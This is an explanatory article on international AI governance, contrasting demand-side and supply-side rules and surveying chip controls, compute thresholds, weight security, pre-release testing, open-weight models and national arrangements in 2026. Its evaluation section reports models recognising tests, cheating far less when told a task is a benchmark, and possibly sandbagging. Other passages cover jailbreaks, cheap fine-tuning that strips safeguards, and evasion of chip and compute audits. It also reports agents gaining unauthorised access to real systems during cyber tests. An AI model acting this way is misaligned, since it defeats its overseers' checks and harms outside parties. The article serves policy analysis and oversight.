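# Demand-side and supply-side approaches to international AI governance

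## What the two approaches are

International AI governance is the mix of treaties, standards, voluntary agreements and institutions through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Supply-side rules govern how companies develop, evaluate and release frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They also govern the chips and computing power ("compute") that these models need. For example, a supply-side rule might require a company to test a new model for bioweapons knowledge before selling it. Demand-side rules govern how people, firms and governments adopt, deploy and use AI systems, and how those systems affect the people and countries that receive them. One such rule might require a hospital to keep a doctor in charge of diagnoses.

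Nearly all governments have something to regulate on the demand side, but few do on the supply side, because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. The distinction therefore matters a good deal to the United Nations, which has 193 member states, and to specialised agencies such as UNESCO (education, science and culture) and ITU (telecommunications), which have their own treaties, members and budgets.

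### One model, from chips to effects

A language model that will one day answer patients' questions in a rural clinic depends on a long supply chain. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, report that several participants at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, traced the AI supply chain back to mining. At the chip stage, ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines, NVIDIA in the United States designs the most advanced chips and TSMC in East Asia produces them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, found a single dominant provider at each of these three steps.

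A developer then assembles the chips in data centres and trains the model, first on text, images and code, and later by letting it act and learn from the results. The developer's staff, and sometimes government testers, then test the model for dangerous capabilities. According to the Panel, the companies largely design these tests, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Finally, the developer releases the model, and may give it to selected partners, sell it as a service or publish its trained parameters ("weights") for anyone to download.

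The supply side ends there. The clinic still needs access to the model, which means a connection, a cloud service and an interface through which its software can send requests. It then has to adopt the model, which the Panel says requires skills, usable data, changed routines and room to experiment. Effects come last and depend heavily on the setting. An AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy in India (a narrow system, not a frontier model) reached more than 600,000 people and helped to save thousands from preventable blindness, but it worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment.

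The Panel describes this later part as a separate chain that runs from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. The first stage, technology, includes mining, chips, training, testing and release. That is a sensible starting point for explaining how AI reaches an economy, but most of a supply-side regulator's work would fall within that single stage.

Release is also an imprecise boundary between the two approaches. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can neither monitor how people use the model nor withdraw it. But a model sold as a service stays on machines the developer controls. The developer can restrict it or switch it off at any time, so it keeps deciding whether and how to offer the model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information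 about a deployed model emerges. This is a supply-side duty, even though it takes effect after release.

### Accascina's claim

Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, applied the distinction to the UN in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, a July 2026 opinion essay for PassBlue, a news site that covers the organisation. He reviewed three years of output, including the Global Digital Compact, the report *Governing AI for Humanity*, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and ITU's annual summits, and saw "a single posture" in all of it. He argued that the UN treats AI as something to receive, steer towards the Sustainable Development Goals, monitor for its effects on society and fit with ethical guardrails. The demand side is "where all the UN's substantive engagement currently sits". On the supply side, where laboratories build, test and release frontier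 models, he found "no meaningful UN presence at all". He wrote that there was no multilateral body whose technical staff can examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs, and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders. He proposed a small UN evaluation unit, with nuclear inspection as the precedent.

This argument contains two claims. The first is that UN texts and programmes deal only with the reception and use of AI. The second is that nobody from the UN has the access or the skill to examine a model while a company is building it. A single serious UN text on developers' duties would damage the first claim but not the second. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026, four months after the essay, that states should agree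 on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that accountability must reach the companies that build them. Those are supply-side subjects, but the speech did not place UN inspectors in any laboratory.

Incident reporting, one item on Accascina's list, also doesn't fit neatly into his own division between demand and supply. Many AI incidents happen while a system is in use, and a bank or a hospital may well notice them before the developer does. A reporting system would collect facts from the demand side and deliver them to people on the supply side.

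### Older names for similar lines

Accascina also uses "upstream" and "downstream". Replying to a reader, he wrote that nobody can govern AI's social consequences effectively without engaging "the design choices upstream that produce them". Safety engineers use the terms in a similar way, with a different emphasis. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) define upstream safety as concerning what a model can do and which controls its developer builds in, while downstream safety assesses a product in the place where it works. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs limits on the force it applies because frail residents move unpredictably. In a factory, the same robot is more likely to hurt the workers who service it, so the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin. Testing at the manufacturer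 cannot determine which control a given building needs, which is a good reason not to treat demand-side rules as second best.

"Downstream" can refer to development as well as use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) applies the term to anyone who modifies another developer's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

According to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), AI bills almost always distinguish the creator of a general-purpose model from the developer who builds an application on it. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" as one that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions, and a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can go into many downstream systems. The distinction between model and application is based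 on the object being regulated, whereas the distinction between supply and demand is based on the stage and the actor. OpenAI trained the model GPT-3.5 and also ran ChatGPT on top of it, so it was both model creator and application developer.

Lawyers also have trouble distinguishing models from systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent pair of definitions. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. Their cases show why the distinction matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material because components they had added, not the underlying model,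 had elicited it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model. If so, the remedy changed the application without resolving the complaint.

### What "demand side" means in tobacco and drug control

"Demand-side" and "supply-side" have settled meanings elsewhere in international law, and readers who apply those meanings to AI will be misled. In its overview of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the WHO groups Articles 6 to 14 as measures to reduce demand, including taxes, smoke-free workplaces, advertising bans and help with quitting. Articles 15 to 17 reduce supply by targeting smuggling and sales to minors and by supporting other livelihoods for growers. Drug control makes the same distinction. In the 1998 declaration reproduced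 in TNI's *UNGASS Resolutions on the world drug problem*, states agreed that demand policies should aim to prevent drug use and reduce the harm it does.

Demand-side policy on tobacco shrinks the producers' market. The UN's work on AI has no comparable aim and may enlarge the market, because it promotes use as well as regulating it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, where the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give countries a basic level of compute. Some critics think this undercuts the UN's other goals. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a July 2026 commentary,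 argued that spreading AI and challenging market concentration are different objectives, since faster adoption brings more users and investment into an economy that large technology companies dominate.

The same kind of measure can also be demand-side in one field and supply-side in another. The tobacco treaty treats rules on the contents of cigarettes, and on what manufacturers must disclose about them, as demand reduction, but the equivalent rules for a frontier model would be supply-side. Medicines may be a better comparison than tobacco. In the UN General Assembly's *Addressing and countering the world drug problem* (2024), states deplored the scarcity of controlled pain-relief drugs in many developing countries and called for wider access with safeguards against diversion. This combination of access and safeguards is much closer to what the UN wants from AI than tobacco control is.

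### A test for any instrument

The labels' meanings vary, so it is safer to ask who must act under each instrument, at which stage, and whether the duty is binding and compliance is checked.

The actor may be a developer, the developer's host state, a deployer such as a hospital or ministry, or a receiving state. It is often not the party mentioned most in the text. For example, a resolution that expresses much concern about AI companies may contain requests only for governments.

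A rule is classified by the stage at which its duty applies, which can differ from the stage of whatever triggers the duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold that could bring a developer under special rules: properties of the company, such as its headcount; the cost of the model; the model's performance on tests; and its impact, such as the number of its commercial users. A law that required a developer to run safety tests once its model had enough users would be a supply-side rule, even though its threshold is measured on the demand side.

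In practice, legally binding arrangements don't always include independent checks, and some voluntary ones do. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models under voluntary agreements, so specialists examine real models, but no developer has to submit one. The tobacco treaty binds its parties, but much of its governing conference's information about compliance comes from the parties' own reports. The drug treaties combine obligations with an independent monitor, the International Narcotics Control Board. The EU AI Act is unusually clear about who must act, at what stage, and how binding the duty is. As Williams and colleagues explain, it legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them.

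### Whom UN bodies can oblige

The UN General Assembly can create bodies and instruct UN officials, but it mostly makes recommendations to states. In *International cooperation against the world drug problem* (2000), for example, it "urges" governments to ratify the drug treaties and "requests" reports from UN staff. The states' obligations come from the treaties. The Assembly established the Scientific Panel in 2025, and UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

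The Secretary-General can convene states, propose measures and press for them, but no state has to comply. In Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and suggested they might start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to the AFP report *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* in The Express Tribune (2026). The Security Council can bind all members, but the session he addressed the next day was an open debate.

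A specialised agency can adopt recommendations, which are a form of soft law. Such norms are harder to enforce than treaty rules, though they can still carry force and win adherents, as the literature review *International AI Institutions* points out. An agency can also give states a place to negotiate a treaty. States negotiated the tobacco convention at the WHO. It took effect in 2005, once 40 states had joined, and had 183 parties by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). Even this treaty places its duties on governments, which must then pass laws for companies. The Assembly, the Secretary-General and the agencies cannot order an AI developer to open a model for testing, so the accountability Guterres asks for can reach companies only through the states that host them.

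### Hard cases

Capacity-building is the most common source of confusion between the two approaches. The Panel argues that the AI divide concerns influence over development as well as access, and that countries may need coalitions to pool data, money, compute, energy and talent. A coalition that trained a frontier model would certainly be working on the supply side, but it would be adding a supplier, and Accascina's complaint is that the UN does not oversee the existing ones. A regional pool offering basic compute would more plausibly be used to adapt open-weight models to local languages, which is preparation for use. So capacity-building belongs on the demand side unless it produces frontier models or equips a country to examine them before release. In either case the actors are funders and receiving states, and usually nobody has a binding duty.

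Rules on fine-tuning also have to be classified as supply-side or demand-side. A developer may train its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and someone else may fine-tune the model to remove that refusal. Regulators can put duties on the person who modifies the model, require the original developer to limit what others can modify, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect that duties on the original developer, which are supply-side, will be necessary. A duty on a medical software firm that adapts a released model is demand-side, unless the firm's version is itself a frontier model.

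Other texts claim to cover both supply and demand. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2023 UN University working paper, examined development, deployment and oversight together, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics addresses the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such texts have to be classified clause by clause, because a text can mention development without governing it, or contain supply-side clauses even if most of its clauses concern use. A clause that asks governments to assess the systems their ministries buy is demand-side, while one that asks them to require tests before a model's release is supply-side. A principle addressed to all "AI actors" at every stage covers supply but governs very little if no one is responsible for carrying it out.

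Access to models has both supply-side and demand-side parts. Accascina reports that the US Department of Commerce allowed Anthropic to release its most capable model to about a hundred American institutions, two weeks after an export-control order had taken it offline for everyone. This restriction belongs on the supply side because the host state imposed it through a binding order at the release stage, though it may look like a demand-side problem from Nairobi or Lisbon, where local institutions cannot get the model. A developer's own choice to serve only selected partners would also be on the supply side. The demand side covers what the receiving country lacks, such as reliable power, data centres and trained staff. Shared processors can help with those shortages, but they cannot run a model whose weights the developer withholds.

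## How the development and release of frontier models can be governed

Few organisations can build a frontier model, so governments have few points at which they can intervene. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA each hold 80% or more of the world market for their part of the chip supply chain. The three largest suppliers hold over 60% of each of the markets for high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and paid access to foundation models. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of the notable models, so company staff make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

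Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This concentration helps governments that host these companies, but a government that hosts none of them cannot withhold chips or summon a developer.

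### Chip controls

Regulators can first control the development of a frontier model when its developer buys chips, before training begins. To do so, they have to know who is buying and where the chips end up. They can then require export licences or make large purchases conditional on good conduct. Belfield favours making purchases conditional, so that a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. A registry with a unique number for each chip, backed by random audits, would help officials check that chips stay where the buyer said they would.

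Smugglers can evade controls on chips. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. If they all ran in one data centre, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they would need almost four months to match the 2 × 10^25 operations that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. One network of this size could therefore supply a developer some years behind the frontier, but a leading developer would need many such networks.

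Buyers can also get around the controls legally, by renting chips in another country's cloud or by using larger numbers of lower-grade chips that the rules don't cover. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked under export restrictions when it built R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it released in January 2025 and presented as a rival to the leading closed systems. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was also Chinese, and it was about three months behind the best closed ones by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A government therefore can't rely on chip controls alone to keep near-frontier models in a few hands. This doesn't prove that the controls have failed, because nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got without them.

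### Compute thresholds

Ideally, governments would regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. They do know in advance roughly how much compute they will use, so governments use that as a proxy for capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which special rules apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

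The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Belfield reported in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny.

A regulator can check a developer's figure with a short calculation. During training, the model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, which makes six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the total is

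6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This developer would have extra duties under the EU's threshold and none under a threshold of 10^26.

The compute needed for any given capability keeps falling as developers find better data and training methods. As an illustration, if it fell to a third each year, a developer could build an equally capable model below the EU's threshold after about 14 months. Even if it only halved each year, this would be possible within two years.

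| Years later | Compute for the same capability, threefold yearly gain | Compute for the same capability, twofold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each cut would bring in more developers, many of them with modest budgets. Belfield instead expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. Which way it should move depends on its purpose. To examine the most powerful new models, whose capabilities nobody knows yet, regulators would need a threshold that rises with the frontier. They would need a separate, falling threshold to catch every model that could, say, help a novice make a pathogen.

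Training compute also leaves out some of what makes a model capable or dangerous. Developers now get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Removing a model's safeguards also costs very little. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The Commission's guidelines give duties to someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant, and fine-tuning on this scale would fall far short of that threshold.

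### Reporting of training runs

Until recently, governments usually heard about a new frontier model when its developer announced it. Under a reporting rule, the developer has to tell the regulator before training starts. Belfield suggests that this notice could grow into a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, information security and plans for testing. Nuclear power plant operators already have to produce something similar. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they do with rocket launches.

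A reporting rule imposes little burden because few companies can train at this scale, and each does so only once or twice a year. Checking the reports is harder. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. This protects trade secrets, but a chip serving customers could look like one training a secret model, so the auditor would need detailed usage records for comparison. The method works only if the auditor has a list of the chips, which won't include smuggled ones.

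A developer might also spread one training run over many smaller sites, or over several countries, so that no regulator sees a large run. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken the whole case for governing AI through compute. Even an honest notice has limited value if nobody can predict what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues call this the "unexpected capabilities problem", so they want assessments before training, before release and after release.

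### Security of model weights

Training can cost billions of dollars, but the result is a file. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model above takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it can run it without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune away its safeguards.

The regulator has to examine the developer's computer security, buildings and staff vetting, and can then set a minimum standard. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while SL5 is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. That assessment is more than two years old, but it shows that the industry was far from able to withstand an attack by a state when governments began to write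 rules for frontier models.

An inspector can confirm that a developer's security measures are good but may never learn that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file is still there. Attackers can also use distillation, which doesn't require the weights. They put large numbers of questions to a model through its ordinary paid service and train their own model on the answers. Outside testing can also weaken security, because evaluators sometimes need access to a model's internals, and every additional person or organisation with that access is another possible source of leaks.

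### Pre-deployment evaluation

Before release, an evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. The evaluator needs more access than an ordinary customer, which may include a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Based on the results, a regulator could order more tests or stronger safeguards, or delay the release.

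The Panel concludes that assurance about frontier models rests largely on developers' goodwill, because developers choose most of what government experts see, whereas medicines and aircraft go through standardised independent assessment. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It was the first time the company had bypassed AISI, which had no power to require submission. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

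Those tests ran into a second problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. The Panel warns that models could lower their own scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that people could instruct them to do so. A dishonest developer could therefore give a model that instruction to get it past a regulator.

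The 96% figure measures how often the model thought about being tested, not how often it changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit provides some evidence on behaviour. Its reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of which way those choices moved, or how far. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much less to trust the rest of the audit.

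A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempted models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who had seen only the 7% figure would have badly overestimated Fable 5.2's honesty. The paper describes the work as very tentative, and it covers a single task over a few days.

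Evaluators can respond to evaluation awareness by building tests that more closely resemble real work, though these cost far more than a quiz. They can also keep measuring after release, with real users, or train a classifier on the model's activations to detect dishonesty. Outsiders can train such a classifier for a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Evaluation awareness therefore makes the shortage of access more serious, because a model's visible answers become weaker evidence.

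Testing can also cause harm. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the fixes, which included live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and says most evaluation work could resume by the start of October. A regulator that required testing before every release would have to decide what happens to releases during such a pause.

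### Conditions on release

A regulator can set terms for a model's release if it has test results and the developer's plan for who will get the model, through what channel and with which safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the assessed risk should determine the terms, which would range from unrestricted release to no release, with many models falling in between. In Belfield's proposal, the regulator can refuse authorisation until the developer runs more tests, adds protections or retrains the model on different data.

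Developers now mostly set their own rules for developing and releasing frontier models. The Panel notes that leading companies have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but the companies define these thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

Conditions that rely on safeguards are less effective when the safeguards are easy to bypass. In December 2025 the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the safeguards had improved. AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in earlier models and several hours in a later generation. That would deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group that could spend a few days on it.

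The most important condition a regulator can set on a model's release is whether the developer may publish the weights, because the developer can't respond to a new jailbreak once users have their own copies.

### How much time a restriction buys

Keeping one model's weights private delays the spread of its capabilities only briefly, because other developers catch up and publish the weights of their own models. Raschka measured this delay by counting the days between the release of each major open-weight model and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model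 had been released.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, puts the lag at 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI looked only at cyber capabilities and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

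Withholding weights probably delays the point at which people can download a model with a given capability by two to seven months, and the delay for hacking capabilities is near the upper end. Software companies could use half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can run an equally capable model without supervision. The delay would be much less useful against a danger that takes years to fix, such as weak screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

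The true delay could be longer or shorter than this. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their lead measured from the end of training is probably longer than their lead measured from release. Followers also learn from the models they are chasing, and the Panel says that access to frontier models increasingly matters for producing the next generation. If a developer let only a few partners use its model, distillation would become harder and followers might slow down. But people who don't need to download a model can get the capability as soon as any rival sells a similar service.

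### The dispute over open weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publication is irreversible. Gomes cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can strip a model's safeguards in minutes and that techniques for preventing this don't yet work well enough.

Gomes accepts this danger but argues that restricting open-weight models may make things worse. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, an institution can run an open-weight model on its own machines or send its data to a foreign company. If governments block open-weight models, Gomes expects some users to turn to informal channels, smuggled chips or providers in countries with looser rules, where regulators see less. Restriction would also leave part of the danger in place, because the cheap fine-tuning attack worked on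 a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as on an open one.

The evidence for this displacement is too weak to support the argument. Gomes relies partly on the chip-smuggling case, in which people evaded hardware controls, and on a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both show that people evade bans, but neither compares the harm done with and without a ban on open weights. There is also a good response to the point about GPT-3.5 Turbo: a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and turn a customer away, which is impossible once the customer has the weights.

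Advocates of restriction can also reply that most of the benefits don't require frontier models. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A rule for the few most capable models would not affect that model. But a ministry that wants a strong general-purpose model under its own control would lose real benefits, including the assurance that no foreign supplier can switch the model off.

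Gomes proposes controlling the hardware instead of the model weights. Chips would record and certify what they run, and would limit large jobs that lack a certificate. This could allow the weights to be distributed widely while exposing large-scale misuse. It would do little about chips already in use, a problem Gomes acknowledges, or about smaller models on consumer computers.

The effect of a national ban on open-weight models depends on what other countries do. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Ergo, was about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's measure. A purely American ban would have left the most capable downloadable model on the market and sent American users to it. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The case for withholding weights is much stronger when a model has a dangerous capability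 that no downloadable model has yet, and it weakens once another developer publishes an equivalent.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release conditions don't apply to a model that its developer never releases. The developer's staff can still use it to write code, run experiments or build its successor. Outsiders may not know it exists, and a thief or a disloyal employee could do as much damage with it as with a released model, or more if the unreleased model is more capable.

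A frontier model can accidentally harm people outside the company that develops it, even when it is not serving customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. None of the models, which included an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was serving a customer at the time, so a rule that took effect only with commercial use would not have covered any of the four cases.

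Inside AI companies, safety depends heavily on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and written reasoning. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

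To cover internal models, a regulator has to act before the point of sale. Reports of training runs would reveal that a model is in development, and security rules would apply to its weights even if it was never sold. Belfield also proposes independent evaluations throughout training. A law could require an evaluation before a company's own staff used a model on a large scale, which would treat internal use much like a release. Acting this early would be more intrusive than regulating from the point of sale, and the company would have to let evaluators in while it was still competing to finish the model.

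### Incident reporting

When something goes wrong, the regulator needs prompt notice and enough of the model's logs to work out why. It can then require the developer to warn the people affected, fix the fault and reassess the model. The EU's rules will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and MIT maintain independent incident databases.

A developer can report only the incidents it has noticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. This led them to a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the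 9.2 million that an automated first pass had flagged and found no further cases of similar severity.

Preparations for an outside review revealed the January incident. A legal reporting deadline of a few days would not have revealed it sooner, because such deadlines normally start when the company becomes aware of the problem. This suggests that a reporting duty would work better if regulators or independent evaluators could also request the logs. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's machines, the developer has no logs to hand over, so the first report has to come from the model's users or the people it harmed.

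## Who controls development and release today

The United States has the most power over frontier development because American companies make most of the leading closed models. China has similar power over its own developers. The EU has few frontier developers, but it can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell in its market. The UK relies on its testers' expertise and the companies' goodwill. The table shows their main arrangements in early December 2026.

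| Arrangement | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Closed frontier models, for up to 30 days before release |
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Models from five developers |
| US export-control letters | Binding on the company that receives one | The models named in the letter |
| US accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls and audits at the companies that signed |
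| UK AISI testing | Voluntary | Models that developers choose to submit |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | General-purpose models offered in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Binding, with fines | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| China's AI export controls | Draft, but exporters must already register | 23 AI technologies |

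### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process, and developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The order requires no licence or permit, so companies can legally decline. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, while CAISI's parent body has only an advisory role. The order does not directly mention testing, and the only stated purpose of the access is to decide whether a model is covered.

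CAISI tests models under separate agreements, which it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the order's access scheme would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

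The administration finished the detailed framework for the order in early August but did not publish it. People briefed at the White House described it to Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so the review would probably miss problems that arise while a company uses an early version internally.

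The framework is also unclear about foreign governments. Axios' sources did not know whether any could be among the "trusted partners" that get early access. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that it was still unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A complete ban would end the UK's pre-release tests of American models, but AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its November release, which suggests that there is no such ban.

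On 29 September, Trump signed a further voluntary agreement with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Until then, a company that dismissed its auditor would face no legal penalty.

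### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's strongest intervention so far came ten days after the executive order, under a different legal power. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

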